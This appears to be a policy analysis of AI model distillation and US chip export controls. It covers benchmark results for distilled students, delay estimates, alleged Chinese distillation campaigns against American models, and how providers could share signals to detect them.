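API customers who train a student model on a teacher's output must choose between buying its reasoning traces and its plain answers. The traces are five to 20 times longer, so training on them takes correspondingly more compute. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) tested whether the benefits justify the extra compute. They had Alibaba's Qwen3-235B answer each prompt twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. They then trained Qwen2.5 students of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on one set of answers or the other and compared them on 18 benchmarks.

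Students trained on reasoning traces usually scored higher than students of the same size trained on plain answers. On open-ended mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter student trained on traces scored 55.4, slightly better than a 14-billion-parameter student trained on plain answers. For a given amount of training compute, however, plain answers gave better results, because the developer could train a larger student. On general multiple-choice questions, for example, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on plain answers used a fifth of the training compute of a 3-billion-parameter student trained on traces and did about as well.

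Every student in this study had a teacher, so the study can't show how much a teacher saves. It helps explain why published estimates differ so much, since the saving depends on what the developer holds fixed. The comparison favors larger students partly because Alibaba had already paid to pre-train them. A lab that can download a large base model for free may get more from a modest set of plain answers than from a huge set of traces.

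*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) shows how well a small student can perform with commercial teachers. The researchers trained Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, separately on two sets of roughly 5,000 problems each, one from GSM8K (a collection of school word problems) and the other from MATH. The table also includes their results with an open-weight teacher, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

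| What the student trained on | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Problems and final answers only | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8 | 14.8 |
| Reasoning from the open-weight teacher | about 57 | about 15 |

On school problems, the student's score rose from almost zero to over 50%. On MATH, training on final answers alone raised its score to 11.3%, and training on a teacher's reasoning added at most five points. The length of the reasoning may partly explain this small gain. Allouah and colleagues limited the open-weight teacher to about 1,000 tokens per problem, and under that limit the teacher itself solved only 62% of MATH.

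The open-weight teacher was at least as useful as the commercial ones on GSM8K and about as useful on MATH. A developer training a student model therefore needs access to closed models only for skills that no open-weight model has yet.

A student model that is already capable may gain nothing from distillation. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 answers from the larger Qwen3-14B as a baseline for testing defenses against distillation.

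| Test | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, mathematics (%) | 68.4 | 67.8 | 78.4 |
| HumanEval+, programming (%) | 94.5 | 91.5 | 98.8 |
| MT-Bench, conversation (out of 10) | 8.04 | 8.20 | 8.44 |

The changes are small enough to be chance. For instance, the drop on HumanEval+ was five problems out of 164. But the teacher was ten points better at mathematics, and the student closed none of that gap. Jiang suggests that the two models had too much of their pre-training in common. The dataset was also small, and the teacher had its reasoning mode off. DeepSeek used 80 times as many examples, with R1's full reasoning, and its student of the same size scored over 90% on such mathematics problems.

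### Why narrow skills transfer cheaply

The GSM8K training run used too little compute for the student to have learned arithmetic from it. Even if every example had been as long as the training setup allowed, the run would have taken about $6 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, or little more than a dollar of H100 time at the efficiency assumed earlier. The Llama model had presumably learned to add and multiply in pre-training. The examples mainly taught it to write out the steps before answering, a habit that a few thousand demonstrations can teach. MATH also requires algebra and geometry that a model of this size may not know well enough to use.

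There is no such shortcut for facts, because a student model has to see a fact, usually several times, before it can recall it. Smaller models can also store fewer facts. That would explain why the R1 students fell behind faster on science questions than on MATH, and why OpenAI's mini models are weak at recall.

The ability to work independently for a long time is difficult to distill because the student has to learn from its own mistakes, which a teacher's answers don't contain. Most of these studies use tasks that a model finishes in a single answer, so they provide little evidence about work that lasts for hours. Even on these shorter tasks, Boizard and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter student came within five points of its teacher on multiple-choice questions but stayed 17 points behind on open-ended mathematics.

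Specializing can also damage a student's other abilities. When Boizard and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter student only on mathematical reasoning traces, it scored 48.6 on general open-ended tasks, compared with 59.8 for one trained on plain answers to mathematics problems. At 14 billion parameters, the gap was under two points.

An actor who wants one dangerous skill wouldn't mind that loss, so the average multiplier for broad ability may understate the saving for some of the capabilities that chip controls are meant to delay. Building a working attack from a published security fix, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox, looks like a fairly good candidate for transfer with little compute. The skill is specific, and a program can check whether an attack works, so a developer can discard the teacher's failures and then let the student practice. If the saving were close to the one on MATH, it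 would cancel a tenfold compute gap, and the only remaining delay would be the wait for access and the training time.

Breaking into a large company network takes many dependent steps and constant recovery from errors, so that skill probably transfers less well through distillation. Helping someone through a failing biology experiment also draws on broad knowledge. But none of these studies measured a dangerous capability, and the few closest to doing so tested programming with short exercises. This gap is important because the multiplier for hacking could be two or 50.

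### How much Chinese laboratories depend on it

In their joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI describe distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI development. They base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which they say make development timelines "significantly shorter".

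The scale of distillation shows how much effort went into it but not how much it helped, and some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It names 12 American models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Those two can't have contributed to the original R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, though later versions of its models could have used them.

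The advisory's claim about Moonshot is more informative about timing. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, and Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights by July 27. If the claim is right, Moonshot finished K3 less than seven weeks after first getting access to Fable 5, presumably by adding the data late in post-training. But K3 only matched closed models from late April.

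Nathan Lambert, who works at the Allen Institute for AI and writes Interconnects, thinks distillation helps unevenly. A laboratory with no training program for a particular skill can gain a lot very quickly, while other uses add little. Lambert expected the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. Moonshot and MiniMax took far more, which Lambert puts at 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is enough to improve post-training noticeably, since Olmo 3's worked examples totaled about 20 billion tokens. Lambert still wouldn't call distillation "a crucial factor" in what these laboratories can do, and doubts that its effect is easy to express as a time gap.

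CNAS answers that these are skilled companies in a very competitive market, and that a campaign this large would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it weren't worthwhile. That is a good argument that distillation is worth more than it costs, but not that the gain is large, because a teacher model's answers are cheap next to a large training run and companies would buy them even for a modest gain. CNAS also points to Chinese engineers who have spoken of a reliance on shortcuts, and to China's smaller industry for expert-written training data, which may leave its developers dependent on American models.

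That dependence does not have to last, however. American companies pay specialists to write out solutions in medicine, law and mathematics, and Chinese companies could pay Chinese specialists to do the same. This would be slower and much more expensive than querying Claude, so Chinese companies that lost access to American models would lose time and money, but they could probably still make progress.

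A delay at Z.ai gives some idea of how much time distillation saves. The company planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and missed that date. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay "partly" to better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, until new limits on foreign computing power put that in doubt. Before those limits, the safeguards may therefore have delayed the release by a month or two at most, and other problems account for some of that. This is one anonymous account of one model, and the effect could grow if the safeguards keep improving.

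Larger figures in the press combine several causes. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, the state of Chinese chips, and the crackdown on distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes a clampdown on both chips and model access, so neither article isolates the effect of distillation.

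ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, offers a rough comparison with companies accused of distillation. In 2023 its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned its researchers from distilling rival models, accepting slower progress as a result. Stan (2026) notes in *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* that several smaller Chinese companies have since overtaken it, and that Anthropic has accused those companies of distillation but not ByteDance. ByteDance is also not among the six companies the American agencies name.

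This is what we would expect if distillation gave the smaller companies a large advantage. Epoch AI also guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro used a lot of compute relative to its ability. But it says the same of Grok 3 and Grok 4, so a company can be inefficient for other reasons. ByteDance may have had different priorities, less suitable data or worse luck with its methods, and outsiders can't check how strictly its researchers followed the ban. We can't tell these explanations apart because one side of the comparison has only one company.

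A proper test would train the same Chinese base model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS explains that nobody outside the laboratories can do this, because the base model and its training data are private and the distilled answers are scattered across the records of several American providers. Even with access to all of these, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The result might also go out of date quickly, because laboratories keep changing how they use teacher models.

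Analysts also cannot determine how much distillation saved by examining the finished models. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. Distillation could produce that pattern, since programming skill may be easier to copy than the ability to solve such puzzles. But CNAS concedes that a laboratory with limited compute would produce the same pattern by concentrating on commercially useful skills.

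### From multipliers to months

In the delay formula, a multiplier of $m$ shortens the delay by

$$\frac{12 \ln m}{\ln(gh)}\ \text{months}$$

where $g$ is the yearly gain in training efficiency and $h$ is the yearly growth of the actor's compute. The table keeps $h = 1.5$, as before. A multiplier of 2 is a cautious reading of "several-fold", 3 is close to the Apertus comparison, and 6 is the upper bound from Olmo 3.

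| Yearly efficiency gain, $g$ | $m = 2$ | $m = 3$ | $m = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 12 months | 20 months |
| 3 | 6 months | 9 months | 14 months |
| 10 | 3 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| 50 | 2 months | 3 months | 5 months |

With a tenfold gap and $g = 3$, the delay of 18 months falls to about 13, 10 or four months, depending on the multiplier. But if waiting for access and training together take four months, the delay can't be shorter than that, so an actor with $g = 10$ and a multiplier of 6 saves about six months, not eight. The minimum may be under two months if a laboratory can add a teacher's answers late in post-training, as Moonshot allegedly did.

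The two ends of the range from two to 20 months are not equally likely. For a well-funded laboratory and a broad capability, a saving of five to nine months seems a reasonable central guess, based on a multiplier of 3 and values of $g$ from 3 to 10. This guess deserves little confidence, because the multipliers come mostly from small models and easy tests, and some estimates of $g$ already include part of the saving.

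The observed gap between Chinese and American models can't settle the matter. It averaged about seven months, and with a tenfold compute gap the formula gives seven months in several ways:

| Yearly efficiency gain, $g$ | Multiplier, $m$ | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 months |
| 10 | 2 | 7 months |
| 35 | 1 (no distillation) | 7 months |

All three values of $g$ lie within the interval that Epoch AI's Anson Ho considers plausible. The same seven months could therefore mean that distillation removed 11 months of delay, three months or none.

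For hacking, where open-weight models trail by four to seven months, even a well-funded laboratory would often do just as well to wait for someone else to release weights. With a tenfold gap and $g = 3$, distillation beats waiting only if the multiplier is above about 4 to 6. But if the developers of those open-weight models distill closed ones, the short release lag already reflects part of what distillation saves.

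The table is less informative about the lead over a rival whose models keep improving. American laboratories distill too, and they can use their own unreleased models as teachers, which Chinese laboratories can't query. If distillation cuts both sides' compute needs by the same factor, the compute gap between their newest models doesn't change. A student also can't easily surpass its teacher by imitating it, though Lambert mentions that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it so well.

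## Whether chip limits slow the labs that release weights

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model at the start of December 2026, comes from Moonshot, a Chinese lab that is short of chips. Most of its closest competitors are also Chinese. Anyone who waits for published weights therefore depends largely on companies that US export controls aim to slow. If the controls do slow them, the release lag grows for everyone, including criminal gangs that the controls cannot affect directly.

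The delay formula gives a rough idea of how much the lag could grow. If every laboratory that publishes strong weights lost half its compute and nothing else changed, each would need an extra

$$\frac{12 \ln 2}{\ln(gh)}\ \text{months}$$

to reach a given capability. With $h = 1.5$, that is about six months if $g = 3$, three if $g = 10$ and two if $g = 50$. A release lag of four months would become six to ten months.

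### How a shortage of chips could delay a release

A lab has to divide its chips among experiments, training runs and serving customers. Experiments account for most of AI companies' compute spending, according to Epoch AI. A lab with fewer chips tests fewer ideas or takes longer to test them, and its final training run has to be smaller or slower.

Serving customers also takes chips that a lab could use to train its next model. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days of launching Kimi K3 in July because it didn't have enough compute to meet demand. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) reports that in November DeepSeek cut off long conversations and capped daily use for free users. Neither report says that a shortage of chips delayed a training run.

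Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that distillation is only a partial way around the chip shortage, because distilling on a large scale also takes advanced chips. In Anthropic's view, limits on chips therefore restrict both ordinary training and distillation. CNAS emphasizes instead that distillation eases the shortage, because American servers generate the data.

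The compute estimates support CNAS's argument for plain imitation. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Training a model like GLM-5 on that much text once would take about $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or 0.35% of its pre-training compute, and cost about $47,000 at the rental price used earlier. Anthropic's argument is stronger for reinforcement learning, where the student model has to make its own attempts, and for the experiments that show which answers are worth training on. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it sells the teacher model and has long supported export controls.

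### What the shortage has done so far

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI spent even more. This comparison leaves out Alibaba, a much bigger company that also publishes weights. It also compares spending, so it would understate the gap in computation if Chinese companies pay more for the same amount.

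The size of individual training runs points the same way. These are Epoch AI's estimates for three leading Chinese open-weight models of 2025 and, for comparison, a closed American one:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | $4.0 \times 10^{24}$ | 139.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, updated version | July 2025 | $4.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 145.3 |
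| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | $4.2 \times 10^{24}$ | 145.1 |
| GPT-5 (closed, speculative estimate) | August 2025 | $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 150.0 |

All three Chinese models took roughly a fifth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-4 two years earlier. Their training runs hardly grew during 2025, as we would expect if chips were scarce. But their scores rose by about six points, so the gains must have come from better methods and data, perhaps including distilled data. A chip shortage can apparently limit the size of a developer's models without stopping the developer from improving them.

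DeepSeek's V4 is the best-known case of a late release. After R1 came out in January 2025, Chinese regulators encouraged DeepSeek to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company couldn't complete a successful training run for its next model, even with Huawei engineers on site. Index.vn's *After 15 months of silence*, a fairly weak source, cites a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek lost nearly a year before going back to Nvidia chips for training.

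DeepSeek had not yet released V4 when TechCentral.ie's *Waiting for DeepSeek* (2026) was published on April 10, 2026. The model came out later that spring, about 15 months after R1. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster attributed the delay to adapting V4 to Huawei's chips, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account*. The account described this as a strategic shift toward Chinese hardware, which is a more flattering explanation than failed training runs would be.

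Either way, the delay shows how much time a laboratory can lose by replacing Nvidia's chips. US controls alone probably account for only part of it, because Chinese regulators had pushed for the switch and DeepSeek could evidently still get Nvidia chips when it needed them. DeepSeek kept improving its older models in the meantime. The V3.2 model it released in December 2025 scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index, five points above R1.

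### The November 2026 rule and Moonshot's estimate

Until recently, a Chinese laboratory could avoid much of the shortage by renting chips abroad. In early November 2026, Moonshot was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips at European cloud companies, which US law did not yet bar from selling computing power to Chinese customers (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). Later that month, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule against this practice, which it said was meant to keep companies from evading existing restrictions through data centers in third countries (BIS, 2026).

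According to Morrison Foerster, the rule has since November 19 required a license from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips knowing that they will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies worldwide and covers chips already abroad if their owner later transfers them to such a use.

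Compute counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centers that work as a single system count as one. A laboratory that had the whole allowance to itself could run dozens of copies of GLM-5.2, but it would need almost nine months to repeat GLM-5's pre-training. The rule therefore affects large training runs much more than small-scale use.

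Data centers that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. If they don't, they risk losing access to American chips. The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company expects this gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times. That is the worst case, because Moonshot would keep some access if American officials grant licenses or if it can use data centers that stay below the threshold.

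A longer interval between releases also doesn't necessarily mean a longer release lag. Suppose Moonshot is three months behind the frontier when it publishes a model. If its next model takes a year but incorporates a year's worth of frontier progress, it will still be three months behind on publication. If it incorporates only six months' worth, Moonshot will be nine months behind, and at the same pace it will be 15 months behind with the model after that. We can't tell from the reported estimate which of these the company expects.

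Z.ai's overdue GLM-5.5, which has roughly three trillion parameters, may be an early example of the rule's effect. The Business Times reports that the new limits could push its release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On November 23, Z.ai instead released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, built on an existing one with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. If that is true, Z.ai has avoided part of the delay by improving a model it had already trained.

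### Why one late laboratory may not matter

The release lag depends on whichever laboratory publishes a matching model first. If laboratory $j$ would publish one after $L_j$ months, then

$$L = \min(L_1, L_2, \ldots, L_n)$$

and a delay at one company changes nothing if a competitor is ready. While DeepSeek struggled with V4, Alibaba and Moonshot both published models well ahead of R1.

A slowdown that affects every publisher also adds less delay when there are several of them. If only one laboratory published weights, every six months, the average wait for a new capability to be released would be three months. Doubling the interval to a year would raise that to six months. With four equally good laboratories taking turns, each publishing every six months, doubling every interval would raise the average wait from about three weeks to six. The controls lengthen the release lag substantially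 only if all the leading publishers fall further behind in ability.

A chip shortage may even encourage some releases. A company that can't serve all its customers has less to lose when other companies host its model, and it may earn money from them. In August 2026, Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting Kimi K3 and wanted up to 30% of the revenue, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). Under such a deal, those companies' chips would serve customers that Moonshot could not.

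### Four years of short lags

The main evidence against the argument that chip limits slow these labs is that leading open-weight models still trail closed ones by only a few months, even though the United States began restricting chips in October 2022. Kimi K3.1 Pro had one of the shortest lags.

Laboratories with few chips also have a strong reason to use them well. Epoch AI points to DeepSeek's methods for using less memory and simplifying reinforcement learning, and suggests that a laboratory with small training runs can try riskier ideas. A shortage of chips also encourages distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which describes increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs, partly to offset the chip controls.

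Chinese chips are also taking over some of the work of running models for customers. Before DeepSeek released V4, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's newest chips, largely to run the model for their customers, according to The Information. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Even if these chips are still hard to train on, a lab that serves customers on them can use more of its Nvidia chips to train its next model.

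Describing the laboratories as having faced "four years of controls" is misleading. Allen explains in *Written Testimony* to the House science committee that DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules. Allen adds that the famous $5.576 million figure for that model covers only the final pre-training run, not the hundreds of experiments before it. The Trump administration then shelved a worldwide chip rule that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025, and Asia Times reports that Chinese firms quickly exploited the resulting gap.

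Moonshot may not have developed Kimi K3 under tight controls either. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July 2026 that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, possibly for training. The GB300 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which the United States does not allow China to buy. If Kratsios is right, K3's short lag is evidence that the controls leaked, but it does not show how quickly Moonshot could have finished K3 without those chips.

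A stable lag has at least two possible explanations. The controls may have failed, because laboratories got enough chips anyway or found that they could do without them. Or the controls may have slowed laboratories just enough to cancel the advantages of following someone else. A follower knows which ideas succeeded and can skip many that didn't. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with little public information about how it worked. With such advantages and unlimited chips, Chinese laboratories might have caught up completely.

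Epoch AI leans toward the view that compute matters. It guesses that the gap in ability has been stable because the compute gap has been stable. It also doubts that efficient methods favor labs with less compute, because labs with more can copy whatever the others publish. In April 2026 it quoted Tang Jie of Zhipu AI as saying that the gap with American AI may be widening. The short lags of Moonshot's later models don't fit a widening gap, but those models came out before the November rule could have had much effect.

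### How to tell the explanations apart

The November rule could help settle whether chip limits slow these labs, because it should hurt those that rent many chips abroad more than those that train mainly in China. If the renters' lag grows by several months more than the other labs' lag, scarce chips were probably slowing the renters. If the renters do lose their foreign compute and their lag stays the same for a year or so, chip limits have little effect on release dates.

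American companies are also making distillation harder, which could slow all the Chinese laboratories. A general slowdown would therefore not show that chips were the cause, which is why the comparison between Chinese laboratories matters. Open-weight developers outside China would be a useful second comparison. If they also fell further behind, the most likely reason would be faster progress at the leading closed laboratories.

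It will take time to learn whether chip limits slow these laboratories. A laboratory that loses its foreign chips in mid-February and needs three months for a training run could publish its first model made without them in May 2027 at the earliest, and models released before then will have used compute from before the deadline. The licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China earlier in 2026 also make the effect harder to measure. If a laboratory bought many of those chips while losing access to foreign data centers, its release dates might hardly change even though both policies affected it.

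### If a developer outside China publishes first

Tighter controls on China can lengthen the release lag only until a developer outside China publishes a matching model. OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It scored 139.6 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as R1 but well below the Qwen model Alibaba had published two weeks earlier.

If every Chinese lab stopped releasing weights, the release lag might settle at around six months, judging by a single recent American model, Amazon's Ergo. It could be longer if developers outside China learn a lot from Chinese releases, or shorter if they would publish stronger models without Chinese competition. Export controls would not prevent releases by these developers. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the Trump administration supports open-weight models even as it accuses Moonshot of distillation.

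## Distillation campaigns and the government response

American AI companies had been accusing Chinese laboratories of distillation for months before the White House accused Moonshot in July 2026. On February 12, OpenAI sent a memorandum on the subject to a House committee, and Google's threat researchers published a report. Anthropic published the most detailed account on February 23.

### What the companies reported

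Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so none of the three could simply have opened ordinary accounts. Nathan Lambert's estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens covers all three companies. If their exchanges were equally long on average, the total divides like this:

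| Company | Exchanges | Share | Tokens | Main skills it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 79% | 120–310 billion | Programming agents, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 21% | 30–80 billion | Agents, programming, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1% | 1.4–3.6 billion | Reasoning, grading answers |

We can therefore infer little about DeepSeek from the large total. CNAS compares the total with the worked examples that DeepSeek used to train R1, which Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. A third of Lambert's total would be eight to 21 times the size of that dataset, but DeepSeek's share was probably smaller than the dataset. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek is still among China's strongest developers, and suggests that its use of Claude may have been closer to normal industry practice.

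Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same actors. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic detected it, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. For a laboratory with working accounts, the wait for access in the delay formula can be as short as a day.

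Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't verify much of this. Reports from Google and OpenAI make it more credible, although all three companies compete with the accused laboratories. Google counted over 100,000 prompts in one campaign to collect its models' reasoning, which would be 1 to 2.5 billion tokens by Lambert's method, but it didn't say which company was responsible. OpenAI reported that distillers changed their methods as it added protections. These figures cover only the campaigns the companies noticed and disclosed, so the true volume is probably larger.

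### The September advisory and its evidence

On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies that Anthropic had named. In their advisory, the agencies accuse all six of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. "Billions of tokens" is too vague to improve on Lambert's estimate.

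The agencies list the American models that several of the companies used and the skills they wanted, but don't publish the records behind these claims. The agencies may have intelligence they can't release. Outsiders can still check whether the dates fit, and many of the DeepSeek dates don't.

Eight of the 12 models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out too late to have been used for the original V3 and R1. The earliest of these was Claude 3.7, released in February 2025. Two others, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't match the name of any OpenAI model. The other two, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, came out early enough but are not reasoning models. OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model that R1 came close to in performance, isn't on the list.

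For most of the models listed, then, the claim can only be about later DeepSeek releases. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, late enough to have used Claude 3.7 or the previews of Gemini 2.5, and released V3.2 in December. But the advisory dates this distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all came out after that, so either the list or the period must be wrong.

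Other entries are odd too. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download without a false account. MiniMax's list includes Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released about three weeks after MiniMax released M2, so again it could only have helped an update to M2, not the original release it supposedly improved.

The campaigns may well have happened as the agencies describe. The advisory's account of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax is broadly consistent with what Anthropic reported. But the advisory is unreliable on which American model contributed to which Chinese one, and it can't be used to determine how much the distilled data helped.

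In July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed more direct evidence, saying the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones, according to Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text, and another model trained on that text can pick it up. If the government published its tests, other researchers could check them.

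Cheung also cites a study, led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in which responses from Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified the model as Claude and responses from DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. These responses are weaker evidence of a campaign, because a model can learn such statements from web pages that contain other models' answers.

### What Chinese documents add

The documents that Reuters reviewed in November 2026 include papers that openly describe using American models. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and made 10,750 training examples in two languages for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese.

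These projects were small. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges were about 2,600 times as many as the 5,000 answers from o1. The papers show that distilling American models was a normal research method in China, but they can't confirm the large campaigns.

Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation, partly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. The documents do not instruct companies to distill American models, so they do not show that Beijing ordered the distillation campaigns.

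Some of the research has military uses. Cheung describes a paper in which members of a Chinese military unit distilled GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarize computer code almost as well. Because Chinese journals take one or two years to publish, most of the papers Cheung reviewed concern American models from 2023 and 2024. Cheung considers distillation important to Chinese AI but "not decisive".

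In December, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that many Chinese developers were turning to Gemini because Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation harder. This suggests that the restrictions work but add little delay when only some companies have them. A developer that wants a skill needs only one teacher model that has it, so its wait depends on whichever such model is easiest to distill. Restrictions at Anthropic and OpenAI mainly protect the skills in which Claude or GPT is ahead of Gemini.

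### Why no single company sees a whole campaign

The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic found come to an average of about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could also reach. A campaign becomes visible when someone can connect many accounts and see that they want the same thing. CNAS explains that the information needed for this is scattered among several kinds of company:

| Who handles the request | What it can see | What it misses |
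|---|---|---|
| Model developer, through its own API | The request, the account, where it comes from and how the customer behaves over time | Requests for the same model through cloud companies |
| Cloud company that hosts the model | The same, for its own customers | Requests that go to the developer or to other clouds |
| Commercial routing service | Which customer sent the request | Whatever the customer sends by other routes |
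| Unauthorized reseller | Sometimes the customer and the request, sometimes very little | Varies with its role |

When a customer uses Claude through Amazon, the request goes to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or nothing of it. Amazon promises customers that it will not share their requests or the answers with the companies that make the models. If a laboratory splits its GPT-5.5 requests among OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, each company sees only part of the distillation campaign.

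Routing services such as OpenRouter are legitimate businesses that give software developers a single connection to many companies' models, so a program can switch to whichever is cheapest or still working. The company that hosts the model may see only that a request came from OpenRouter. OpenRouter knows which customer sent it but has no obligation to tell the host. Some customers run their own routing software, so no outside routing company has a record of their requests.

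Unauthorized resellers, known in China as transfer stations, sell access to American models that customers there can't buy directly. Most of their business seems to be ordinary. CNAS says they serve a broad range of developers and researchers, and that the leading reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites has made over 50,000 sales. Their infrastructure is concentrated in Hong Kong and Singapore. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests.

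Resellers profit from hiding their customers, so they have no reason to help identify them. One reseller lists banned accounts among its normal business expenses. But the model's host processes the text of every request and can look for suspicious ones without knowing who sent them.

American companies could piece together more of each campaign if they shared what they see. CNAS says they are deterred by antitrust law, which can prohibit cooperation between competitors, and by the Stored Communications Act, which limits what a provider may disclose about its customers. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to state that companies may exchange technical warning signs, such as account details and coded fingerprints of suspicious requests, without revealing what customers wrote. Technology companies already share similar fingerprints of terrorist material.

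CNAS would build this exchange on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members have begun to share information. But Elon Musk's xAI was not a member when CNAS published its report in June. CNAS would also include the American routing services, which have a reason to cooperate because they depend on access to American models.

### What the US government has done

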